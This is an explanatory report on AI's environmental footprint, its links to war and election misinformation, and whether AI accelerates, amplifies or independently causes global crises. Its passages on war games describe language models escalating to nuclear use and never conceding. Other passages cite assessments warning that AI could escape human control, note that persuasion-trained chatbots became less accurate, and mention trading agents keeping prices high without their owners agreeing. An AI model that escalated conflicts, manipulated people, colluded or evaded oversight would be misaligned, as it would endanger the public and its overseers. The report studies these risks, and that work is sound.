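Schön and colleagues cite a projection that AI will withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027, about half as much as the United Kingdom uses in a year. The world withdraws around 4,000 billion cubic metres a year, so AI's share would be below 0.2%. But water is expensive to move, so it is hard to relieve a shortage in one river basin with water from another. A data centre that might do little harm beside a large river could compete with farms and households for water in a dry region. *AI for a Planet Under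 Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI is likely to increase water use even in some areas that already face scarcity.

### Uses that raise or lower emissions

Oil and gas companies use AI in exploration, transport, refining and leak detection. One expert whom Schön and colleagues interviewed compared AI to fracking, which gave companies access to reserves they could not previously exploit. If AI makes extraction cheaper, more oil becomes profitable to produce, and lower prices encourage people to burn it. AI that finds leaks could instead reduce emissions of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. Outsiders can't easily measure either effect. An interviewee said most of the available information came from promotional videos and occasional reports, because the companies keep the details secret.

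AI could also raise energy use by making the economy grow faster. The IEA estimates that this extra growth could increase world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. Energy demand would rise less than output because much of the growth would come from services in rich countries, which need relatively little energy.

However, the IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of global final energy consumption. That is more than three and a half times the electricity data centres are expected to use in 2030. If emissions fell in proportion, the reduction would be several times larger than data centres' emissions.

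This estimate depends on companies and governments removing the barriers to using AI this way. Energy companies say their biggest problem is a lack of digital skills. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that policies to promote AI in the energy sector cover less than half of world energy demand, and that open data policies cover only 10% of electricity consumption. The 13 exajoules are therefore a potential saving, while data centres are already using electricity.

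The possible saving of 3% is close to the 1–4% increase that AI-driven growth could cause, so even the direction of AI's overall effect is uncertain. Subtracting one estimate from the other would be misleading because they use different measures of energy. The IEA expects energy policy and energy technology to matter much more than AI-driven growth.

AI can help people adapt to climate change as well as reduce emissions. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI forecasting model alongside its conventional one in February 2025. It found that the AI model was more accurate on many measures and used about a thousand times less energy per forecast. Better forecasts save lives only if people receive the warnings and can act on them, as with the food aid programmes that the UN's scientific panel described.

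Galaz and colleagues reviewed more than 8,500 publications and found great potential for AI in research on climate, oceans and freshwater. They say AI's net effect on emissions remains contested. Google DeepMind helped fund their work and employs two of its contributors, which is a reason for some caution about their optimism. Schön and colleagues focused on risks and concede that their assessment may seem pessimistic about technology.

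### The rebound effect

A rebound effect occurs when greater efficiency makes something cheaper or easier, so people use more of it and lose part of the saving. Suppose a delivery company burns 100 litres of fuel to deliver 1,000 parcels, and AI route planning cuts the fuel used per parcel by 20%. Cheaper, faster delivery then attracts more orders.

| Increase in parcels | Fuel used | Effect on the 20-litre saving |
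|---|---|---|
| None | 80 litres | The company keeps all of it |
| 10% | 88 litres | The company loses 40% of it |
| 25% | 100 litres | The saving disappears |
| 40% | 112 litres | The company burns more fuel than before |

If efficiency cuts energy per use by a fraction *s*, the saving disappears when use grows by *s*/(1 − *s*). The last case in the table is Jevons' paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the demand for coal. Schön and colleagues use "Jevons' paradox" and "rebound" as synonyms, which can make efficiency seem more futile than it is. In the second case there is a rebound, but the company still burns 12% less fuel.

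Self-driving cars show how much AI's effect on emissions can depend on people's behaviour. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, cites research finding that automation cuts a car's operating emissions by 21% on average, and other estimates that it could lead households to drive between 2% and 47% more. With both effects combined, total operating emissions could fall by as much as about 19% or rise by as much as about 16%, and would stay the same if people drove about 27% more. Once manufacturing and infrastructure are included, self-driving electric cars may emit about 8% more than ordinary electric ones.

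Rebounds can also spread beyond the original activity. A household that saves money on fuel may spend it on a flight, and cheaper goods can make a whole economy consume more. These effects are harder to measure because they involve many unrelated purchases.

The same difficulty affects claims about AI's own efficiency. Meta found that its electricity demand for AI kept growing despite large efficiency gains, partly because the gains encouraged new uses. Schön and colleagues treat this as a clear industrial example of rebound. But demand for AI might have grown quickly anyway, and Meta might have used more electricity without the gains. To measure the rebound, researchers would have to estimate how much people would have used AI if its efficiency had not improved.

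### Systemic environmental risks

AI could also change institutions and infrastructure in ways that make environmental damage harder to stop. Schön and colleagues define systemic environmental risks as large-scale harms that arise less from AI's direct use of resources than from how it becomes part of the economy, society and nature. These harms can spread from one sector to another, reinforce themselves and become irreversible.

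The framework has three levels. Structural conditions make harm more likely: a few companies hold most of the power, regulation is weak, markets reward fast growth, and outsiders can't see how AI systems work or what resources they use. Under these conditions, amplification mechanisms such as rebound effects and dependence on existing infrastructure increase the damage. The resulting impacts include depleted resources, lost local knowledge, and ecosystems and societies that recover less easily from shocks.

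The levels also feed back into one another. For example, a powerful company might lobby against a rule requiring it to disclose its energy use. Without disclosure, regulators would find it harder to show that stricter rules are necessary, and the company could keep expanding.

The evidence for the main links is uneven:

| Claimed link | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Greater efficiency leads to more use | Measurements and models for some products, such as self-driving cars |
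| Data centres prolong dependence on fossil fuels | Data on planned gas plants, but not on how long they will run |
| Powerful companies weaken environmental rules | Examples, such as the dilution of environmental provisions in the EU AI Act |
| A fault in a shared AI model damages several sectors | Mostly theoretical argument |
| Hope for future AI solutions delays climate action | Mostly theoretical argument |

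Schön and colleagues based the framework on a review of selected literature and six interviews, two for each of three case studies. They say the interviews illustrate the framework rather than provide evidence for it. The framework is a useful list of links to investigate, but it does not show how common or serious they are.

AI's link to fossil fuels is among the best documented. American data centre developers who face long waits for a grid connection are planning their own gas plants. The IEA expects 15–27 gigawatts of these plants to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Satellite images show that about a fifth of the American projects have started clearing land or building. To make the supply reliable, developers need 30–70% more generating capacity than their data centres demand.

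If these plants ran at 60% of capacity and emitted 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, a typical rate for an efficient gas plant, they would emit roughly 30 to 60 million tonnes a year. They could operate for 30 years or more. The added emissions would be smaller if the data centres would otherwise have used gas power from the grid, or if their owners later kept the plants only as backup. The number of new plants alone is therefore not enough to determine how much fossil fuel use AI has locked in.

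AI might also weaken public support for climate policy by spreading false information. Pérez-Ortiz argues that AI is connected to the polycrisis through such effects on behaviour and through its use of energy and materials. Pérez-Ortiz also claims that AI systems designed without regard for their wider consequences are more likely to increase instability than to reduce it. Testing this claim would require an agreed measure of instability and a comparison with similar systems designed more carefully.

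### When heat, drought and energy shortages disrupt AI

Climate change can also harm AI. Hot weather makes data centres harder to cool just as people turn on air conditioners. During London's record heat in July 2022, cooling failures forced Google and Oracle to shut down some equipment there. Such conditions are becoming more common. August 2026 was the hottest month on record, according to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026). The World Energy Outlook that Evans describes puts the world on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century.

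Drought can deprive data centres of cooling water, as in the Cascade Institute's scenario, and reduce the output of hydroelectric dams. Pérez-Ortiz notes that jellyfish multiply as oceans warm and can clog the cooling systems of coastal power plants. A data centre might then lose power even in mild weather.

War in the Middle East has disrupted shipments of liquefied natural gas through the Strait of Hormuz and pushed gas prices in Asia and Europe to their highest levels since the 2022–23 energy crisis, according to the IEA. This makes electricity more expensive for data centres in many regions, though American ones are less exposed because the United States produces most of its own gas. The IEA's director, Fatih Birol, said the crisis was also speeding up the switch to electric vehicles and other electric technologies. An energy crisis can therefore make AI more expensive while reducing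 emissions elsewhere in the economy.

Shortages of grid connections, turbines and memory chips limit how quickly companies can expand AI, and so how quickly its emissions can grow. But these shortages do not always help the climate, because a developer who cannot get a grid connection may build a gas plant instead.

Data centres cause less than 1% of global energy-related emissions, so they contribute very little to the heatwaves that disrupt them. The feedback can be much stronger locally. A heatwave is more dangerous when data centres have already pushed a grid close to its limit, and a strained grid makes the data centres more likely to lose power. The IEA suggests offering developers faster grid connections if they agree to cut their consumption when electricity is scarce. That would leave more power for air conditioning during a heatwave, although some AI services might slow down or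 stop.

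## Does AI worsen armed conflict and the spread of false information?

AI could make war more likely by speeding up military decisions, encouraging officers to trust faulty advice, driving arms races and helping small groups obtain weapons. Most of the evidence comes from simulated crises. AI has made political fakes cheap and common, and chatbots can out-argue champion debaters in text conversations. But harmful fakes drew very few views in the one election where researchers measured this closely, and there is little evidence that AI has changed an election result. False reports have occasionally worsened tensions between countries, but the clearest case did not involve AI.

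### Four routes to war

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that the alarm was false, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds, not missile launches.

The World Economic Forum warns that faster decisions could leave no time for such doubts, but AI could also give leaders more time. If a system checks satellite data in ten seconds instead of five minutes, leaders have almost five more minutes for discussion. Speed is dangerous mainly when governments use the time saved to act sooner, and fear of a rival's first strike pushes them to do that.

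People may also trust a machine's advice too readily. In 2024 six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that the military had used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, although the military knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts had to check each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, human approval did little to catch errors, which would be evidence that over-reliance on AI makes wars deadlier but not that it causes them.

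Over-reliance is especially dangerous in nuclear warning because real attacks are rare. If attacks occur at a yearly rate *a*, false alarms occur at a yearly rate *f*, and the system never misses an attack, the share of alarms that are real is *a*/(*a* + *f*). Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000 each year and there is one false alarm every ten years. Only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. If AI cut false alarms to one a century, still only about one in 100 would be real.

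That improvement would be valuable, since each false alarm is a chance for a fatal mistake. But officers who have never seen a false alarm may be more willing to believe the first one they see. Governments keep most of their records on such systems secret, so outsiders can't tell which effect would be stronger.

Some governments may want less human control. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when backed by an automated system, because leaders have less power to back down. That reduced power would also make it harder to stop retaliation after a false alarm.

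An arms race can raise the danger before anyone uses the new weapons, because it leaves less time for testing. Part of the added risk therefore comes from haste rather than the technology itself, and an agreement that both sides trusted could reduce that part.

AI could also help small groups obtain weapons that once required the resources of a state. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and trained chemists, but it still produced an impure agent and killed far fewer people than it might have. AI can supply some missing expertise, but not ingredients, equipment or practice. Cyberattacks need little besides software. The software flaws that AI models found in 2026, which the UN's scientific panel described, are therefore the strongest evidence that AI could help small groups obtain weapons.

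### War games with language models

To see how language models behave in a crisis, Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

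The table shows how often each model reached or passed three levels of escalation.

| Model | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column overstates how often the models chose all-out war. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and this caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

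GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. This fits the fear that time pressure encourages escalation, though Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when they were losing, and at most reduced the violence.

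These results do not show that AI advisers would start a nuclear war. The models played leaders rather than advisers, in a game that somebody had to win, and nobody would die if they chose badly. In games, people also take risks that they would avoid in real life, and Payne's game had no human players for comparison.

In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a scenario about a crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and that their choices depended strongly on how the researchers framed the scenario.

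An earlier experiment found a similar tendency in five older models. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes how eight simulated countries responded to one another over 14 days, choosing from 27 actions. All the models were prone to sudden escalation and to building up arms. Tensions rose at first even in games that began without an invasion or a cyberattack, and no model de-escalated over the course of a game.

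But models differ widely. In another test in the same paper, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A military could therefore reduce the danger by testing models before choosing one. Newer models have since replaced most of the ones tested and may behave differently. The experiments also don't test whether a commander would follow the model's advice, which matters most in a real crisis.

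### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva agreement

According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say armed drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in a few conflicts, but not on a large scale. This is too little experience to show whether fully autonomous weapons make wars more likely to start or spread.

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The talks took place under a weapons convention whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of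 them can block a deal.

Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the weaker outcome a significant achievement, while campaigners said it only delayed the decision for two years. Both descriptions are fair, since governments have a deadline for drafting something but no obligation to restrict any weapons.

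The arms producers' opposition is expected under the arms-race argument, because countries that hope to lead in a weapon, or fear falling behind, have the most to lose from a ban. But their opposition alone doesn't show the race makes war more likely. Even strict rules on autonomous weapons might not cover systems like Lavender, which recommend targets for a person to approve, or AI that warns leaders of a nuclear attack.

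### How much AI-made content is there, and who sees it?

A fake video can do political harm only if people see it and it changes what they believe, what they do or whom they trust. Researchers know more about how much AI-made content exists than about who sees it or how it affects them. The table gives estimates from, in order, *Synthetic Politics* (2025); *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025); and *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026).

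| Election | Material | Share that AI seems to have made |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Posts about the election on X | 12% of images, 1% of texts |
| Canada, 2025 | Images on X, Bluesky and Reddit | 5.9% of images |
| United States, 2023–2025 | Candidates' websites, emails and posts on X | 6.1% of images, 7.6% of texts |

All of these figures depend on software that detects AI-made content and sometimes gets it wrong. In a test on Canadian posts, Livernoche and colleagues' detector correctly classified 99.2% of real images and 77.9% of fake ones. Correcting for both kinds of error raises their estimate from 5.9% to about 6.6%.

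The American figure for candidates' images is much less reliable. When Gueorguieva and colleagues tested their image detector on 340 pictures, it wrongly flagged about 18 of the 170 that an earlier study had classified as not AI-made. That is more than 10%, so such errors could account for the entire 6.1%. Their estimate for text is more reliable because independent tests of the text detector found few false alarms.

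Campaigns rarely disclose their use of AI. Gueorguieva and colleagues found a disclosure on only one campaign website, and none in a sample of 505 posts on X with apparently AI-made images. By 2025, twenty-six states had passed laws that ban deceptive AI content in elections or require labels on it, but candidates covered by such laws used no less AI overall. The laws may still deter deception, because overall use includes legal uses such as ordinary writing.

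Spending on AI-made advertising has grown far faster. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) identified at least 164 such ads by early September. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, puts the final total at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies that campaigns spent less than about $62,000 in 2024. More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. An AI-made ad can be accurate, so these figures don't measure how much false information campaigns spread.

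On average, deepfakes draw far fewer views than genuine images. In Canada, they made up 7.9% of the images on X but drew only 0.5% of the views. Politically harmful deepfakes drew 0.1% of all views, mainly because the people who posted the most deepfakes had few followers.

The argument that fears of AI-made falsehoods are overstated has good support. Falsehoods were already easy to produce before AI, and the hard part was getting people's attention. People also make little use of chatbots for political information. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election.

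However, people can reach an audience by paying for ads or placing stories in existing news outlets. The $187 million was spent promoting ads to voters who had not asked to see them. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. Some outlets published them before OpenAI stopped the operation.

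The Canadian results also cover only six days on three platforms and leave out private messaging. Realistic fake images were less common than jokes and insults but drew more views than most other political deepfakes. A low average could therefore hide a few fakes that matter.

### Can AI change minds and votes?

AI is very persuasive in laboratory conditions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people. The UN's scientific panel reported the study's finding that extra training made models more persuasive, but better instructions also helped, by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to each person had less effect. Methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so a company or campaign that trains a chatbot to persuade people may spread falsehoods without intending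 to.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The debaters in the study had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than they did. Among people who had initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

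Much of AI's advantage came from how much text it produced. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. AI may therefore have a smaller advantage in a speech or a short advertisement than in a long text conversation.

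In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to persuade British adults to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the conversations increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause. AI might therefore be more useful for mobilising an angry group than for converting its opponents, though signing a petition is much easier than joining a riot or a war.

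The researchers paid participants in these experiments, but people outside a study can ignore a chatbot. Suppose 8% of voters consulted chatbots, and every chatbot pushed the same candidate and shifted support among its users by five percentage points. Total support would move by only 0.4 points. That could decide a very close race, but rival companies' chatbots would be unlikely to push the same candidate.

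AI can sometimes persuade people without a conversation. Petrova (2026) reports on a study in which AI persuaded people to moderate their political views, but customised messages and long exchanges worked no better than one basic argument. The debating experiment compared AI with people, not conversations with single messages, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

Real elections have produced little evidence of large effects. According to VICE, the Alan Turing Institute found almost no evidence that AI affected the European elections of 2024. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reaches a similar conclusion about the American midterms. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas, though he might have won by more without the fakes. Still, these results give little support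 to the World Economic Forum's claim that deepfakes have begun to influence elections more.

### Trust and correction

Deepfakes could do damage even if they persuade nobody. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts worry voters will start to doubt genuine material as well as fall for fakes. Research cited by Gueorguieva and colleagues suggests that deepfakes are more likely to reduce trust in elections and the media generally than to make one candidate less popular.

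In a survey cited by the World Economic Forum, 58% of respondents worldwide, and 73% in the United States, were concerned about telling truth from falsehood in online news. But the survey cannot separate AI's effect from that of social media or partisan politics. Some doubt is also healthy. To show that AI is destroying trust, researchers would have to find that people who see deepfakes become less willing to believe genuine videos, rather than just more careful about suspicious ones.

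AI can also correct false beliefs. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues, about 2,000 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. AI can quickly find relevant arguments, which makes it good at both spreading falsehoods and rebutting them.

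Chatbots already give fairly reliable information about elections. Bode and Groome describe tests in which their answers about when, where and how to vote were mostly 92–95% accurate, but less accurate in Spanish. Researchers at the Brennan Center, an American legal institute, found that popular chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about elections. But Ahmed, who worked on the tests, reports that most of the chatbots could not identify AI-made pictures, audio or video, including their own.

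### When a false report reaches a government

An exchange between Pakistan and Israel in December 2016, which The New York Times reported at the time, shows how a false story can affect relations between nuclear-armed states:

1. A website called AWD News published an invented story in which Israel's defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. The story named Moshe Yaalon, who had left the post seven months earlier.
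2. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, took the story seriously. He wrote on Twitter that Israel had forgotten that Pakistan was a nuclear state too.
3. Israel's defence ministry replied publicly that the story was false.
4. The exchange ended without any reported military action.

The first three steps rest on public records, and the causal link between the false story and Asif's warning is unusually clear because his message referred to the invented threat. Any link to war is conjecture. Israel and Pakistan are far apart and were not in a crisis, and the correction came within about a day. The same message might have been much more dangerous between neighbours whose forces were already on alert.

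The claim that AI would have made this case worse is also conjecture. A minister believed a crude story that named the wrong person, so a more convincing fake was unnecessary. AI could produce many more such stories, including realistic videos, and so increase the chance that one reaches a leader at a bad moment. But the simplest protection, checking with the other government before responding, would work against both crude and AI-generated fakes.

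During the fighting between India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, in May 2025, a fake video made with AI seemed to show a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft. Several Indian news outlets repeated the claim, and the video reached a large audience. But there is no public evidence that it changed a military decision, and the two countries agreed to a ceasefire within days.

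False information has also disrupted disaster relief. After Hurricane Helene struck the United States in 2024, rumours spread online that the federal emergency agency was withholding aid from victims. The agency briefly stopped some door-to-door work in North Carolina after reports of an armed threat to its staff. Police arrested a man who said he had believed such rumours. AI-made pictures of the disaster also circulated, but the rumours did not depend on them.

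## Is AI an accelerant, an amplifier or an independent threat?

AI can be all three, and most of the main assessments give it more than one role. The best evidence so far is that AI makes cyberattacks easier and that failures do more damage where people rely on AI. AI has not yet caused a catastrophe in otherwise calm conditions, but that possibility still matters for policy because it would remain even if governments solved every other crisis.

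### The three roles in numbers

A crisis's expected yearly harm is the chance that it happens in a given year multiplied by the damage it would do. Take an invented crisis that, without AI, has a 10% chance of happening each year and would do 50 units of damage. Its expected yearly harm is 5 units. AI could double that figure in three ways:

| AI's role | Calculation | Expected yearly harm | Harm left if the original crisis ended |
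|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 × 50 | 5 | 0 |
| Accelerant: doubles the chance | 0.20 × 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Amplifier: doubles the damage | 0.10 × 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Independent threat: adds a rare disaster | 0.10 × 50 + 0.01 × 500 | 10 | 5 |

If governments permanently ended the original crisis, AI acting only as an accelerant or amplifier would have nothing left to worsen. As an independent threat, it would still cause 5 units of harm a year, so that harm needs remedies aimed at AI itself.

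The difference between an accelerant and an amplifier matters less for spending on the original crisis, because in both cases halving either the chance or the damage would bring the total back to 5. It matters more for decisions about AI. A military can keep AI out of early-warning systems to reduce its effect on the chance of war, while a hospital can train staff to work without AI to reduce its effect on the damage from a power cut.

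AI could also double both the chance and the damage, which would raise the expected harm to 0.20 × 100 = 20. This would add 15 units, while either effect alone would add 5. Removing one of the effects would reduce the total to 10, eliminating two-thirds of the harm added by AI.

More generally, let the original crisis have chance *p* and damage *D*. If AI multiplies the chance by *a* and the damage by *b*, and adds a separate disaster with chance *q* and damage *E*, the expected yearly harm is:

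*abpD* + *qE*

AI is an accelerant if *a* is greater than 1, an amplifier if *b* is greater than 1, and an independent threat if *q* is greater than 0 and *E* is large.

Many writers use "amplifier" more loosely. In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "risk amplifiers" make every kind of AI risk both more likely and more severe. *Article Summary Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* calls AI an amplifier when it helps people design dangerous pathogens. In the stricter sense, such help would make AI an accelerant if it led to more attacks, and an amplifier only if it made each attack deadlier.

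AI's role also depends on which event the analyst is assessing. *Near-term Artificial Intelligence as an Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) defines a risk factor as something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens people's ability to respond to one. If AI-generated falsehoods discourage vaccination during a pandemic and more people die, AI has amplified the pandemic. It has also made the pandemic more likely to lead to the collapse of civilisation, so it is an accelerant of that collapse.

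### Which role each assessment gives AI

The roles in the table depend on what each publisher thinks AI could do. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026* (2026) covers only the military use of AI.

| Assessment | AI's role | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | All three | AI could start wars by accident, deepen polarization and escape human control |
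| Eurasia Group, 2026 | Independent threat | AI companies could exploit their users even in calm times |
| United Nations survey, 2024 | Independent threat and accelerant | AI has its own entry, but the definition includes conflict and misinformation |
| UN scientific panel, 2026 | Independent threat and amplifier | People could lose control of AI, and fakes could weaken the trust needed in other crises |
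| Allianz, 2026 | All three | Its loss categories include AI's own errors, AI-assisted crime and dependence on AI |
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2024 | None clearly | Dependence on AI is a background trend |
| Policy Horizons Canada, 2024 | Independent threat and accelerant | Runaway AI is a disruption that makes others more likely |
| RAND assessment, 2024 | Mainly accelerant | AI could make nuclear war and pandemics more likely |
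| Cascade Institute, 2025 | Accelerant and amplifier | AI makes systems easier to push into crisis and slower to recover |
| Global Challenges Foundation, 2026 | Accelerant or amplifier | Military AI would do its harm through war |

The World Economic Forum lists AI as one of 33 global risks, which suggests that it is a separate danger. But the Forum also describes "technological acceleration" as one of four structural forces that shape the whole range of global risks, alongside climate change, shifts in geopolitical power and population change. Respondents rank the risks but not the forces, so AI's rank does not reflect its role in technological acceleration.

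The Global Challenges Foundation gives military AI its own section, but warns that governments cannot deal with AI, climate change and weapons of mass destruction in "isolated silos". Separate sections make a report easier to organise, so their use is weak evidence that the publisher thinks AI would be dangerous without other crises.

### When AI changes people's incentives

AI could make war more likely even if nobody misused it and it didn't malfunction. The RAND assessment gives the example of a government that strikes first because it believes AI can find an enemy's nuclear weapons.

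Researchers call this a structural risk. The idea comes from Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who argued in GovAI's *Thinking About Risks From AI* that many analysts looked only for misuse and accidents. They wanted analysts to also study how AI shapes its surroundings and how competition between countries or companies shapes AI.

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, divides structural risks into three groups:

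- **Structural causes:** Existing pressures make AI more dangerous, as when competition pushes a company to release a model before testing it properly.
- **AI system causes:** A new system changes what people can do. For example, researchers turned a drug-discovery system to designing chemical weapons, and it produced thousands of candidates in under six hours.
- **Feedback loops:** AI and its surroundings keep making each other more dangerous.

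Kilian's main example of a loop is the rivalry between the United States and China, in which each side's attempt to protect itself gave the other a new reason to hurry. China removed barriers between civilian research and its military, which increased American distrust. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips, and China responded by speeding up its own chip production, while a black market grew for the banned chips.

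According to Kilian, trust, power and incentives drive these risks, and a change in one affects the others. For example, distrust of a rival can encourage a government to deploy untested AI. Kilian concedes that the three groups are hard to separate because each effect can cause the next.

Structural risk fits within the three roles. It explains why AI changes how likely or damaging a crisis is, while the roles describe the change itself. AI that can find hidden missiles is an accelerant of war. AI is an amplifier when it causes distrust that weakens a country's response to a pandemic. A race to release untested models increases the independent threat by making an AI disaster more likely.

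Sam Clarke takes a similar view in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, written with Jess Whittlestone, treating structure as a way of looking at any risk rather than as a separate kind of risk. For example, a park could try to prevent avalanches by stopping every careless hiker or by moving the trails away from steep slopes. Moving the trails may work better because it does not depend on every hiker being careful.

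Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, goes further and claims that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change". If structure is only a way of looking at risks, as Clarke holds, it makes no sense to ask what share of them is structural. But Krueger's claim makes sense if it means that changing the incentives of AI companies and governments would reduce the danger more than catching individual wrongdoers or fixing individual faults. That could be true whether AI is an accelerant, an amplifier or an independent threat.

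Under the structural account, studying one crisis at a time can also miss harm that AI adds across many crises. Ten separate crises like the invented one would have a total expected harm of 50 units a year. If AI raised the chance of each from 10% to 11%, it would add 5 units a year, as much as the independent threat in the example. A study of any single crisis would almost certainly miss such a small change.

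### When AI systems interact

AI systems that each work well alone can cause harm when they interact. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) identifies 17 such risks from earlier research and two invented scenarios. In one scenario, AI agents that trade electricity copy one another and make prices swing, or learn to keep prices high without an agreement between their owners.

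The other scenario concerns welfare payments:

1. A citizen's AI agent applies for benefits. The welfare office's AI labels the citizen "high risk" for fraud, partly because of where the citizen lives.
2. Other public bodies receive the label without the data behind it and treat it as a fact.
3. Their AI systems learned from similar data, so they reach the same conclusion. Officials mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.
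4. The authorities investigate people with the label more often, which produces more records that seem to justify further checks.
5. Some people stop applying for help. The system interprets this as a fall in need, and the government cuts support.

The early steps have precedents. A Dutch system called SyRI used information such as place of residence and household size to look for welfare fraud, and agencies could share its warnings. But SyRI was not a network of AI agents, so it does not show that the later steps would follow. Darius and colleagues present the scenario as a way to identify risks and do not estimate how likely it is.

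Some experimental evidence suggests that interaction among AI agents can cause problems on its own. Larooij and Törnberg built a small social network populated entirely by AI agents, with no algorithm to recommend posts, and the agents still formed hostile echo chambers like those on real platforms. The network was a simulation, so nobody outside it was harmed.

Darius and colleagues explain that a group of agents tends to stabilize if some of its feedback reinforces a change and some restrains it, but can run out of control if all the feedback reinforces the change. For example, language models that learn from web pages written by other language models may pass on more and more errors unless people keep correcting the pages.

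These dangers also fit the existing roles. If trading agents caused a national blackout on an ordinary day, AI would be an independent threat. In the welfare scenario, AI is mainly an amplifier, because it worsens poverty and distrust that already exist.

Interaction changes how people need to test AI. A group of 100 agents contains 4,950 possible pairs, and larger combinations are far more numerous. A regulator that approved each agent separately would have tested none of these combinations. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) recommends mapping how agents interact. It also matches other remedies to how a risk arises, such as checking customers' identities to prevent misuse and analysing past failures to prevent accidents. Two accelerants can therefore need different remedies, because identity checks might stop a terrorist but would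 not correct a faulty missile warning.

### When AI makes other crises less harmful

AI can also be a dampener, something that makes a crisis less likely or less damaging. In the formula, *a* or *b* is then below 1. *Existential risk factor*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, uses the related term "existential security factor" for something that lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe.

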